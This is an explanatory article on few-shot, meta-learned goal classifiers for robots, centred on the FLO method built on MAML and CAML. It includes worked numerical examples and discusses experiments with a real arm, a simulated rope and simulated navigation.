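# Few-shot and meta-learned goal classifiers for new tasks

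## Telling a robot what success looks like with a few examples

A goal classifier, also called a success classifier, is a model that estimates the probability that an observation, usually a camera image, shows a finished task. Robots use that estimate to learn a skill or plan their movements. Training such a classifier ordinarily takes hundreds or thousands of labelled images for every task. In the few-shot version, a user supplies only about one to ten images of success, and the remaining information comes from data on many other tasks or from a large pretrained model.

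*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a robot arm over a table that has a fork and a plate on it. A person wants the fork to the right of the plate.

If the robot had the coordinates of the fork and the plate, one line of code could check for success by comparing their horizontal positions. But the robot has only a camera image, a grid of colour values that doesn't identify the fork, so somebody first has to build a vision system that finds forks and plates in any lighting, even when the arm covers half of them. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that this defeats the purpose of learning directly from images, which was supposed to make such a hand-built system unnecessary. The usual alternative is to add sensors. Xie and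 colleagues list thermal cameras and scales for pouring, motion capture for a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each suits one task in one laboratory, and the next task needs a different setup. Some goals can't be written as explicit rules at all, which is the reason *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for using classifiers instead.

### Why one goal image is too narrow

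One shortcut is to photograph the table once with the fork in place and have the robot make its camera view match the photograph. But if the robot compares the two images pixel by pixel, the arm and its shadow count for far more than the fork, because they cover more of the picture. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) report that the robot commonly moves its arm to where the arm was in the photograph and neglects the small objects. The UC Berkeley project page for the work of Xie and colleagues shows a related mistake, in which the arm pushes a blue bowl to its exact position in an example image and leaves the actual task undone.

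Recent systems compare learned features instead of pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) chooses actions by minimising the distance between the features it predicts for the future and the features of a goal image, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) scores action sequences similarly. This removes some of the noise, but the distance still combines everything in the scene into one number. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, note that an object's position can be perfectly readable from the features and yet barely change the distance to the goal. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) also shows a planner of this type failing to reach its goal in a maze after the background changed.

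Even a flawless distance to a goal photograph would measure the wrong thing, because a photograph shows one arrangement of the table, whereas "fork to the right of the plate" covers a whole set of them, with the plate and the arm anywhere. Taking the distance to the nearest of five photographs has the same problem, with five arrangements instead of one. A photograph can also contain too little information. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a standard robot challenge, observes that a goal image doesn't specify where hidden objects should go and is poorly suited to goals such as one object being inside another. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) raises the practical objection that a robot outside the laboratory rarely has a pixel-precise picture of the outcome.

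### From a classifier to a reward or a cost

A goal classifier replaces the distance with a judgement about the task. Xie and colleagues write it as

$$\hat{y} = f(\mathbf{o}), \qquad \hat{y} \in [0,1],$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ is the observation and $\hat{y}$ the predicted probability of success. For the running example, $f$ should come out near 1 for every image with the fork to the right of the plate, wherever the plate is and whatever the arm is doing, and near 0 for all other images. To see what a robot does with this number, one needs three pieces of standard machinery.

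A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's next action from its current sensor readings. It is written as $\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{s})$, a probability distribution over actions $\mathbf{a}$ given the current state or observation $\mathbf{s}$. In practice, the policy is a neural network that takes camera images, often with readings of the arm's position, and outputs a small movement of the hand several times a second.

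Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number $r(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a})$ that encodes the task, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r(\mathbf{s}_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the length of an attempt and the discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the robot a positive reward on completing the task and zero otherwise, so that maximising the total amounts to maximising the chance of success. The reward has to be automatic. Singh and colleagues put a typical real-world run at tens or hundreds of thousands of states, which is far more than a person would sit and label.

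A planner works out its actions afresh for each situation, without practicing the task first. In Ebert and colleagues' system, the robot first spends a long time making random movements among many objects. A video prediction model learns from these recordings to generate the frames that would follow a given image if the robot took a given sequence of actions. When a task arrives, the planner samples a batch of candidate action sequences, and the model generates a short video for each. A cost function, the only part of this loop that depends on the task, scores the predicted frames, and the planner draws a new batch concentrated around the best-scoring candidates. After a few rounds, the robot executes only the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again, which lets it correct for wrong predictions.

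The classifier can score real camera images to provide a reward for reinforcement learning, or predicted images to provide a cost for planning, where a high probability of success means a low cost. The simplest reward is $f(\mathbf{o})$ itself, but neural networks are often overconfident, so Xie and colleagues give zero reward below a threshold and the predicted probability above it. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, a system for industrial assembly, give a reward of 1 if the probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. This can provide some guidance while the fork is still on the wrong side of the plate.

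### What it costs to train one classifier per task

The standard way to obtain $f$ is still to collect images of success and failure for the task, label them, and fit a network with supervised learning. *WoVR+* (2026), for example, trains a separate small classifier for each task, and for a long job such as packing a phone it trains one for each stage.

Xie and colleagues call providing many examples "onerous", but later figures only partly support this. Luo and colleagues typically collect 200 positive and 1,000 negative images per task by steering the robot by hand, which takes about five minutes, and add some extra data when the classifier makes mistakes. That is hardly onerous for a trained operator who wants one skill and will spend hours training it anyway. Johannsmeier and Narang need more images, roughly 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives for each of their insertion tasks. The case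 for few-shot learning is strongest for a robot that should take on a new household task every day from someone who owns no teleoperation equipment.

A classifier also needs examples of failure, because one trained only on successes can fit its data perfectly by answering "success" to everything. Failures are harder to choose because a task can fail in many ways. The fork might end up to the left of the plate, on top of it, under it or on the floor. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) remark in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that it is unclear how to sample the negatives. The useful ones are often near misses. Johannsmeier and Narang deliberately included half-finished insertions, parts seated at an angle and contact with the wrong slot, and choosing such examples takes some knowledge of how the task goes wrong.

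Xie and colleagues go further and say that supplying failures is counter-intuitive to the average user. They ran no user study on this, so it is better treated as a plausible assumption than a finding. Fu and colleagues instead use the robot's own attempts as the failures, but then the successes alone have to define the task. Singh and colleagues report that this method usually requires on the order of 50,000 goal images when it works from camera input.

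### The few-shot problem, stated formally

The few-shot approach still uses labelled failures, but takes them from other tasks, where somebody collects them once. Its vocabulary comes from meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a new task can be learned from very little data. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, assume a task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, the range of tasks that might come up. Researchers sample the meta-training tasks from this distribution and hold out further tasks for testing. Learning a new task from $K$ examples is called $K$-shot learning.

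For goal classifiers, Xie and colleagues set the problem up as follows. For each meta-training task $\mathcal{T}_i$ there is a small dataset of observations with labels, 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(\mathbf{o}_n, y_n)\mid n = 1,\dots,N\}, \qquad y_n \in \{0,1\}.$$

For a new task $\mathcal{T}_j$ the user gives only $K$ success examples, that is, observations of the accomplished outcome:

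$$\mathcal{D}_j^{+} = \{(\mathbf{o}_k, 1)\mid k = 1,\dots,K\}.$$

The problem is to use $\mathcal{D}_j^{+}$, with the help of all the $\mathcal{D}_i$, to produce a classifier $g_j(\mathbf{o})$ that correctly classifies new observations of task $\mathcal{T}_j$, including failures. In ordinary image classification, $K$-shot means $K$ examples of every class, but here 5-shot means five successes and no failures. Each success example shows what the outcome looks like but, unlike a demonstration, does not show how to reach it.

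In the running example, the earlier tasks might be to put a cup to the left of a bowl or a spoon behind a box, each with a few dozen labelled images showing the arm in random places. The new task is given as five photographs of a fork to the right of a plate. Xie and colleagues argue that five can be enough because practical goals share patterns: in nearly all rearrangement tasks, relative position matters and the arm's pose does not. They concede that if every task were a completely distinct visual concept, the earlier tasks would probably be of no use.

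### Four answers, and where they part

One approach is to meta-learn the classifier, as Xie and colleagues do with few-shot learning of objectives (FLO). FLO trains a shared network so that a small update on success examples from a new task turns it into a classifier for that task. It uses failure examples only during meta-training.

Another approach is to meta-learn a reward function. The user usually specifies the new task with one or two demonstrations, or by stating preferences between pairs of behaviours. The learned function can score intermediate steps as well as the outcome, but the user has to provide a different and often more laborious kind of input.

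Another option is to skip meta-training and use pretrained visual features, the internal representations of a network already trained on a very large collection of images or video. If those features separate forks from plates and left from right, a simple classifier trained on them may need only a few examples. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) similarly predicts rewards from the features of a general vision model, but it takes the task as a written prompt.

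The newest approach uses a general vision-language reward model, which takes images or video together with an instruction and outputs whether the task succeeded, how far it has progressed, or a score. A user can write an instruction such as "put the fork to the right of the plate", and the success examples are either included in the prompt or used to adapt the model slightly.

These approaches differ in what they use, besides a few examples of success, to identify the goal. Five photographs of a fork to the right of a plate also show a fork near a plate, and perhaps a fork on the right half of the table, so the photographs alone can't determine which goal is meant. FLO rules out the wrong interpretations using earlier tasks, while a vision-language model uses the words of the instruction.

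Meta-trained networks and general models also depend on different training data, which matters when a new task is out of distribution, meaning it differs from the training tasks in its objects, camera angle, robot or kind of goal. A network meta-trained on pairs of objects side by side has not been trained on folded napkins. A general model's training data probably includes many napkins, though perhaps few seen from a camera on a robot's wrist.

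The last disagreement is about what happens after training. Accuracy on a fixed set of test images may not be enough, because a policy or planner actively searches for whatever scores well. Singh and colleagues warn that a policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data and collect reward for a success that never happened. In the fork task, the arm might earn reward just by stopping where it hides the plate from the camera. A planner runs the same risk even without moving the arm, because it compares many predicted images and keeps the ones with the highest scores, including any that the classifier has scored too high by mistake.

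## Meta-learning a success classifier from positive examples

FLO assumes that a robot needs to learn only once which features of a scene tend to matter for a goal. Suppose that, besides the fork and the plate, every photograph has a hundred irrelevant features with two possible values each, such as whether the arm is on the left or whether a cup is in view. If these features vary at random, each has a one in sixteen chance of taking the same value in all five success photographs, so about six of the hundred will seem to be part of the goal. The problem is worse if someone takes all five pictures without moving the arm. A classifier trained on those photographs alone has no basis for discarding the coincidences. Data from earlier tasks provides that basis because it includes cases where the same features changed but the labels did not.

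Xie and colleagues extend the argument from relative positions to containers, where it matters whether an object is inside but not where the container stands. They build such patterns into the meta-training data. For the object arrangement tasks, they placed random pairs of objects in many relative positions and photographed each arrangement with the arm in a random position. About a third of the pictures also contained unrelated objects. Each task was one relation between one pair, such as the first object being to the left of the second. There were 122 tasks, each with roughly 25 successes and 45 failures.

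Many photographs served several tasks, so the whole dataset has only 5,490 distinct images. Luo and colleagues' classifiers need about 1,200 images per task, so the shared dataset has about as many images as four or five of their classifiers need. Counting images somewhat understates the effort behind FLO's dataset, because somebody had to arrange the objects in its photographs, while Luo and colleagues record their images in a few minutes of steering the arm. But the effort of collecting FLO's dataset doesn't grow with the number of new tasks.

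In a second, simulated domain, each task is to arrange a rope of pearls into a particular shape. Xie and colleagues varied the rope's colour and its position on the table between examples of the same shape. Most of the failure examples for one shape are success examples reused from other shapes, so they required no extra data collection.

Newer evidence also supports the claim that meta-learning suits relations in particular. Convolutional networks, the standard image networks that FLO also uses, have trouble learning the relations *same* and *different* in a general form. *(Meta-)Learning the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that networks that fail at this under ordinary training succeed when meta-trained.

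### Model-agnostic meta-learning

FLO trains its classifiers with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from Finn and colleagues. A neural network $f_\theta$ has adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$. Ordinary training starts from random parameters and uses gradient descent to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures the network's errors. Each step moves the parameters a little in the direction opposite to the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, along which the loss rises fastest. Training from a random start on five examples mostly produces a network that has memorised them.

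MAML keeps gradient descent and changes the starting point. For a training task $\mathcal{T}_i$, it takes one step (or a few) on a handful of examples,

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This is the adaptation step, or inner step. MAML then measures how well the adapted network does on other examples of the same task, and it adjusts the starting parameters to make the total loss over many tasks as small as possible:

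$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_{\theta_i'}).$$

This second formula is the outer objective. It evaluates the loss at $\theta_i'$ but minimises it over $\theta$, so it optimises how well the network performs after brief adaptation. Computing the gradient exactly requires differentiating through the inner step, which introduces second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that omitting these made computation about a third faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring the loss after adaptation rather than before it.

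A small experiment in the MAML paper shows how MAML differs from ordinary pretraining. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network has to reproduce the curve from a few points. A network meta-trained with MAML can do this from five points, and it gets the whole curve roughly right even when all five lie in one half of the input range. A network trained in the usual way on all the waves at once and then fine-tuned on the five points fails, because the same input had a different correct output in each training task.

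Goal classifiers have this problem. A photograph of a fork to the right of a plate is a success for one task and a failure for the mirror-image task, so a single network trained on the pooled labels would give that photograph a score near the average of its labels.

The gain also appears with real photographs. In the MiniImagenet benchmark, a network must sort pictures into five classes it wasn't trained on, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. With one example per class, fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained network gives 28.9% and MAML gives 48.7%. With five examples per class, fine-tuning gives 49.8% and MAML gives 63.1%.

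### Learning a concept from positives alone

In that benchmark, every class comes with examples, so the pictures of four classes act as negative examples for the fifth. A user who photographs a fork next to a plate provides no negative examples. *Concept acquisition through meta-learning* (Grant et al., 2017), a workshop poster, introduced CAML, which changes MAML only by removing negatives from the adaptation step. The inner loss uses only positive examples, while the outer loss uses both positives and negatives.

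Finn's lecture slides *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2017) describe an experiment in which a network receives one or more positive examples of a MiniImagenet class and has to decide which new pictures belong to it. Finn concludes that a network can learn to learn from supervision this weak. The classes were kinds of object, such as dog breeds, and the experiment did not involve spatial relations or robots.

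The slides explain why meta-learning a classifier from positive examples should work by treating MAML as approximate Bayesian inference. The starting parameters act as a prior, an estimate of which classifiers are plausible before any example of the new task arrives. A few gradient steps then improve the fit without moving the parameters far from the start. This is exactly equivalent to finding the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on the start for a linear model, and only approximately so for a deep network. A classifier that labels everything a success would fit a set of positive examples perfectly, but on this view a few steps from a well-chosen start don't reach it.

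The prior's content depends on the meta-training tasks, as Grant, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) showed in *Learning deep taxonomic priors for concept learning from few positive examples*, a later study with the same positives-only step. They trained one network only on narrow image categories and another on a mixture of narrow and broad ones (Dalmatians, dogs, animals). They then showed both networks five examples of a new concept and compared the results with the choices of 900 people.

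People shown only Dalmatians mostly pick Dalmatians, while people shown several breeds pick dogs of any breed. The network trained on the mixture also generalised more widely when its examples were more varied, but the network trained on narrow categories generalised in the same way whatever the examples were. After seeing examples from only one narrow category, the network trained on the mixture still accepted members of the broadest category more readily than people did. A goal classifier making the equivalent mistake would accept any fork near a plate after seeing five photographs of a fork to the right of the plate.

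### FLO step by step

Xie and colleagues apply CAML directly to images of finished and unfinished tasks. Meta-training starts from random parameters $\theta$ and repeats the following steps.

1. Sample a training task $\mathcal{T}_i$, say "cup to the left of the bowl".
2. Draw $K$ of its success images at random. In all of the published tests, $K$ is 5. Call this set $\mathcal{D}_i^+$.
3. From the task's remaining images, draw a test set $\mathcal{D}_i^{\text{test}}$ with both successes and failures.
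4. Adapt the network by gradient descent on $\mathcal{D}_i^+$ alone. This produces a classifier $g_i$ for the cup and the bowl.
5. Compute the loss of $g_i$ on $\mathcal{D}_i^{\text{test}}$, and change $\theta$ so that this loss would have been lower.

With one gradient step, the adapted classifier is

$$g_i(\mathbf{o}) = f(\mathbf{o};\theta_i'), \qquad \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{(\mathbf{o}_n,\,y_n)\in\mathcal{D}_i^{+}} \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, f(\mathbf{o}_n;\theta)\big),$$

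and meta-training minimises the outer objective

$$J(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[\, \sum_{\mathbf{o}\in S_i} \log g_i(\mathbf{o}) + \sum_{\mathbf{o}\in F_i} \log\big(1 - g_i(\mathbf{o})\big) \Big],$$

where $S_i$ and $F_i$ are the successes and the failures in $\mathcal{D}_i^{\text{test}}$, and $g_i$ depends on $\theta$ through the adaptation step. Both formulas use the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is $-\log\hat{y}$ for a success and $-\log(1-\hat{y})$ for a failure, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of success. Every label in $\mathcal{D}_i^+$ is 1, so the inner loss is just $-\log\hat{y}$ summed over the five images. The test images are always different from the five used for adaptation, because otherwise a network that merely memorised them would score well.

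When the user supplies five photographs of the fork and the plate, only step 4 remains. The system computes the gradient on those photographs, updates the parameters and passes the resulting classifier to the planner or the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The network is small by current standards. It has three convolutional layers, an operation that converts their output into a list of image positions where learned features appear, and one hidden layer of 50 units. The list of positions suits tasks that depend on where objects are relative to each other.

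The choice of normalisation matters more here than in ordinary training. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its average and spread over the images in a batch. If the batch consists entirely of successes, the rescaling depends on the class the network is supposed to detect. Grant and colleagues left out batch normalisation for this reason. FLO uses layer normalisation, which treats each image separately.

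### Why the adaptation step can do without failures

The inner loss is lowest for a classifier that answers "success" to every image, so the step that minimises it seems to lead the wrong way. But the outer objective has access to failures, and it selects a start from which this particular step has a good effect on them. For a small step size, one can approximate the outer loss of a task by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{+}(\theta),$$

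where $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ is the loss on the successes alone. The last term is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Meta-training therefore favours starting parameters at which a step that raises the scores of the five successes is also a step towards classifying the held-out failures correctly. *Few-Shot One-Class Classification via Meta-Learning* (2020), which proposes the same scheme for problems outside robotics, also analyses it with a Taylor expansion and notes that it works with any meta-learner that has an inner and an outer optimisation. *One-Class Domain Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses it to adapt a classifier of several classes to new conditions from examples of the normal class only.

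An example with two numbers makes the mechanism visible. Let an image consist of the fork's side $r$ and the arm's side $a$, each $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. Suppose that the training tasks are "fork on the right" and "fork on the left", equally often, with the arm in a random place. Since the arm never affects the label, the meta-learned model ignores $a$ and predicts

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(wr + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

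with a starting weight $w = 0$ and a starting bias $b = -2$. Before adaptation it gives every image a success probability of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. The weight starts at zero because either side could turn out to be the goal.

The user now provides two successes, both with $r = +1$. For a success, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $wr + b$ is $\hat{y} - 1 = -0.881$. Summed over the two images, the gradient is $-1.762$ for the weight and, since $r = +1$, also $-1.762$ for the bias. One step of size 1 gives

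$$w = 0 + 1.762 = 1.762, \qquad b = -2 + 1.762 = -0.238.$$

A fork on the right now scores $\sigma(1.524) = 0.82$. A fork on the left still scores $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, because the changes in the weight and the bias cancel when $r = -1$. Neither example showed a fork on the left. Its low score comes entirely from the starting bias, which makes the classifier treat an image as probably a failure unless it resembles the successes.

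The outer objective leads to roughly this bias. When the adapted model is scored on one held-out success and one held-out failure, the total loss is 0.82 for a starting bias of 0, 0.32 for $-2$ and 0.42 for $-3$, with a minimum near $-2$. Without the failure in the outer objective, the loss would keep falling as the starting bias rises, and meta-training would produce a model that accepts everything. The best starting bias also depends on the proportion of failures. In FLO's object data, about 20 successes and 45 failures per task remain after the five adaptation images are removed. With that ratio, the best starting bias in the example is about $-2.5$, and the adapted scores fall to 0.77 for the success and 0.08 for the failure, making the classifier more conservative.

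The other thing that meta-training contributes is to ignore the arm. Suppose that the arm is on the right in both success images, and compare the meta-learned start with a start from zeros that uses both numbers, along with the two cases in between:

| Start | Fork right, arm right | Fork right, arm left | Fork left, arm right | Fork left, arm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the arm, bias −2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
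| Ignores the arm, bias 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uses both numbers, bias −2 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Uses both numbers, bias 0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In the last row, a fork on the wrong side scores 0.73 when the arm is where it was in the examples, the same as a real success with the arm elsewhere. Lowering the bias reduces both scores to 0.44 but can't separate them, because the fork and the arm have equal weight after two examples.

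A real network can't drop the arm from its input, because the arm is spread over thousands of pixels. Meta-training has to shape the earlier layers so that the inner step hardly changes how those pixels affect the output. Randomizing the arm's position encourages this, because a classifier that relies on where the arm is in its five examples makes mistakes on the held-out images, where the arm is somewhere else. If a feature never varied during meta-training, such as the camera angle, the outer objective would not have trained the network to ignore it.

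### From one score to a reward, and from one goal to several

FLO's reward is the predicted probability of success if it is above a threshold, and zero if it is below. Xie and colleagues use a threshold because they found that the raw probability works reasonably well but the network's predictions are not always well calibrated, so a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of success. Small errors also add up, because reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards over time. In the example, a robot that left the fork on the left for thirty steps would collect $30 \times 0.12 = 3.6$ without discounting, more than the 3.28 it would get from four steps of real success at 0.82. A threshold of 0.5 reduces the 3.6 to zero and leaves the 0.82 unchanged. But no threshold can separate the success and failure in the last row of the table, which both score 0.73.

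The threshold can't be chosen on the new task, because that requires examples of failure and the user hasn't provided any. Xie and colleagues instead choose it on additional validation tasks with known labels. This assumes that scores mean about the same thing on the new task as on the validation tasks, which is plausible if the new task uses another pair of objects on the same table, but less plausible if it differs more than that.

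A strict threshold also makes all images below it equally worthless, so a reinforcement learner gets no signal that the fork is getting closer until it reaches an image that the classifier accepts. Ebert and colleagues use the same rule in their planner, so if none of the sampled action sequences leads to an accepted image, the classifier gives no basis for choosing among them. They also compare this kind of goal with a much simpler one, in which the user clicks on an object in the camera image and on the place where it should go. Clicking takes less effort than arranging and photographing examples, gives more precise positions, and is less sensitive to clutter. They argue for the classifier only for goals that a click can't express, such as a cup in front of a plate wherever the plate may be.

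For longer tasks, Xie and colleagues use classifiers in sequence. To have the robot arrange three objects, the user gives a few success examples for each of two relations, for instance five photographs of the fork beside the plate and five of the cup behind it. FLO adapts a separate classifier for each relation. The robot works on the first relation until that relation's classifier detects success, then moves on to the second. This avoids meta-training on every combination of relations.

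When classifiers are chained, each one's output serves as both the reward and the signal to stop. A false positive therefore ends a stage early, and the next stage starts before the previous one is complete. While the robot works on the second relation, only the second classifier provides the reward, so there is no penalty for pushing the plate away from the fork. Requiring the outputs of all earlier classifiers to stay above their thresholds would be an obvious remedy, but the procedure that Xie and colleagues describe doesn't include this.

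### Adapting by gradient or reading the examples as context

Gradient descent is only one way to get from five photographs to a classifier. Xie and colleagues write the general form as

$$g_j(\mathbf{o}) = f_{\mathrm{L}}(\mathcal{D}_j^{+}, \mathbf{o};\theta),$$

a function that takes the success examples and a new image and returns a probability. A recurrent network, which processes its inputs one at a time and keeps a memory, can do this without changing any parameters. It reads the five photographs, then the new image, and outputs its answer. Meta-training works as before, with failures only among the held-out images, but the network has to discover for itself how to use the examples.

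In *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, Finn (2018) calls such learners expressive but difficult and inefficient to train from scratch, because they start with no learning procedure. MAML starts with gradient descent, which already improves a classifier in most situations. Xie and colleagues therefore chose MAML for FLO, to avoid collecting a very large meta-training set. In principle, MAML is just as general. Finn's slides report a proof that, under mild assumptions, a deep enough network with a gradient step can approximate any function of the training examples and the new input.

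Experiments from the time favour gradient-based adaptation. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with a memory-augmented network, both without convolutional layers, on Omniglot, a benchmark of handwritten characters. With one example for each of five characters, MAML reached 89.7% accuracy and the memory network 82.8%. Finn's slides also report that MAML degraded less than a context-reading network on tasks outside the training range, for both characters and sine waves.

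MAML's inventors ran these comparisons with small networks trained on small datasets, so the results provide little evidence about today's vision-language models. Those models also learn from context when a user puts success images in the prompt, but they have already been trained on so much data that the difficulty of learning from scratch is no longer a disadvantage. Finn's argument is still persuasive for a laboratory with a few thousand labelled images of its own.

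A third family of methods compares images in a learned feature space. *Meta-Learning Approaches for Few-Shot Learning* (Gharoun, Momenifar et al., 2023) describes the main designs. A prototypical network averages the features of each class's examples into a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. A matching network predicts a weighted average of the example labels, giving more weight to examples that are more similar to the new image.

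Classifiers that take a weighted average of example labels or choose the nearest class prototype don't work unchanged on successes alone. If every example has the label 1, the weighted average is 1 for any image, and a single prototype is the nearest one to every image. These methods need a cut-off distance or an artificial prototype for "anything else". Gharoun and colleagues mention a speech recognition system that generates such a prototype to catch unknown words. A relation network avoids the problem because it outputs a separate similarity score between 0 and 1 for each class.

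Dahia and Pamplona Segundo (2020), in *Meta Learning for Few-Shot One-class Classification*, meta-train a feature space for learning a class from positive examples only. They tested it with an established one-class method, which encloses the examples in a small sphere, and with a simpler variant based on prototypes, and found that the two performed comparably. They suggest that learning good features may matter more than the choice of one-class algorithm.

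If this carries over to robots, much of FLO's advantage could come from features that track objects and not the arm, and comparatively little from the gradient step. Xie and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because they don't compare FLO with another meta-learner given the same 122 tasks. They compare it with pixel distances and with distances in the feature space of an autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and reconstruct images.

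## Tests of few-shot goal classifiers in planning and reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues tested FLO in 2018 on three kinds of task: arranging objects with a real Sawyer robot arm, bending a simulated rope into shape, and walking up to an object in a simulated 3D world. FLO received five success images for each new task, and a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm then used the resulting classifier. The tests measured how well the robot did the task rather than the classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of images.

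| | Object arrangement | Rope shaping | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training tasks | 122 | 360 | 100 |
| Distinct training images | 5,490 | 11,800 | 10,200 |
| Test tasks | 20 | 30 | 9, with 5 trials each |
| New at test time | Objects | Rope shapes | Combinations of known objects |
| Control method | Planning on predicted video | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

The two baselines were simpler cost functions that measured the distance from the current image to the nearest of the five success images, either pixel by pixel or in the features of an autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained on the same images as FLO, but without their labels.

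### Arranging objects with a real arm

In each test task, the robot had to move one object into a given position relative to another. Ebert and colleagues' paper on the planner, which describes the same experiment, adds that the positions came from the eight compass directions and that a run succeeded if more than half of the object ended up in the correct position, a fairly lenient standard. The 20 tasks covered ten pairs of objects, none of which appeared in the meta-training data. The robot was tested with the pair alone, with the pair among other unfamiliar objects, and on two tasks in sequence.

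Both papers plot the success rates as bars without giving percentages in the text, where they report only that FLO did substantially better on average than either distance. The failure analysis allows a rough estimate. Xie and colleagues attribute a failure to the classifier if it accepted a final image that showed no success or rejected a correct plan. They attribute the other failures, about half of the total on single tasks, to the planner and its video prediction model. From this they conclude that the planner could achieve at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable cost function. If the planner fails in about 15% of runs and the classifier in about as many, FLO succeeded on roughly 70% of single tasks, or 14 out of 20. That result is compatible with a true success rate between about 48% and 85%.

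The 85% is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the planner would have completed every task on which the classifier failed, and nobody tried those tasks with a correct cost. Ebert and colleagues' other experiments provide a partial check, since the user clicked on the goal position instead of relying on a classifier. The planner succeeded on 83% of short pushes of 15 cm and on 75% of a mixed set of 16 pushing, grasping and cloth-folding tasks. On pushes of 30 cm, it succeeded 66% of the time with the best object-tracking method and 20% with the worst. So 85% is plausible for objects that start close to their goals, but probably too high for longer moves.

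Some failures are also hard to attribute to either the classifier or the planner. The classifier learned from photographs, but during planning it scores frames generated by the video model. If a generated frame is smeared, the classifier may mistake the smear for a fork on the right of the plate. The plan then looks successful in the prediction but fails in reality. Under the rule above, this failure is attributed to the planner, although a more robust classifier might have rejected the frame.

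The most common failure involved unfamiliar distractor objects. Xie and colleagues suggest adding a wider range of distractors to the meta-training images, through new photographs or data augmentation, but did not test this. A household robot would encounter unfamiliar objects on nearly every table, so this failure matters more than its share of the 20 laboratory tasks suggests.

### Why the distance costs led the planner to the arm

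Both distances led the planner to match the arm's photographed position and leave the objects alone, partly because of the arm's size in the picture. The other reason is how a planner adds up costs over time, which a small calculation with made-up numbers can illustrate.

Suppose that the arm covers 600 pixels and the fork 40, and that the cost of a frame is the number of pixels that differ from the photograph. A misplaced object produces differences both where it is and where it should be, so a misplaced arm costs 1,200 and a misplaced fork costs 80. The planner looks 15 steps ahead and adds up the costs of all the frames. If it parks the arm in the photographed position immediately and never touches the fork, the total is

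$$15 \times 80 = 1{,}200.$$

If it spends ten steps pushing the fork into place and then parks the arm, the total is

$$10 \times (1{,}200 + 80) + 5 \times 0 = 12{,}800.$$

Completing the task has more than ten times the planning cost of ignoring it. The planner can also move the arm reliably, whereas a push may go wrong, which further favors parking the arm. Such a planner may occasionally succeed if the arm happens to knock an object into place on its way.

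Like raw pixels, the autoencoder's features probably give the arm too much weight, because training penalises errors in the reconstructed image pixel by pixel. The arm is large and its position differs in every training image, so the network has to use much of its limited capacity to encode that position. The autoencoder that Xie and colleagues describe reconstructs images at only 32 by 32 pixels, where a fork covers a few pixels at most.

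FLO's classifier, by contrast, learned from examples in which the arm's position had no effect on the label, so moving the arm away from its photographed position to push the fork is not penalized. To illustrate the difference, Xie and colleagues scored a successful plan found by FLO under all three costs. FLO's cost fell sharply along the plan, while the two distances fell much less, even though every frame was closer to success than the one before. These are individual examples chosen for illustration, but they show how a planner can fail to choose the right plan even when it is among the candidates.

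### Shaping a simulated rope

In the rope experiment, a simulated gripper had to push a rope of pearls into a shape shown in five images. Xie and colleagues generated the shapes automatically by having the gripper move randomly until at least one pearl had moved more than 10 cm. Each resulting shape became a new task. Each of the 360 meta-training tasks had 30 success images. The failures were success images from other tasks and a shared pool of 1,000 images from random movements.

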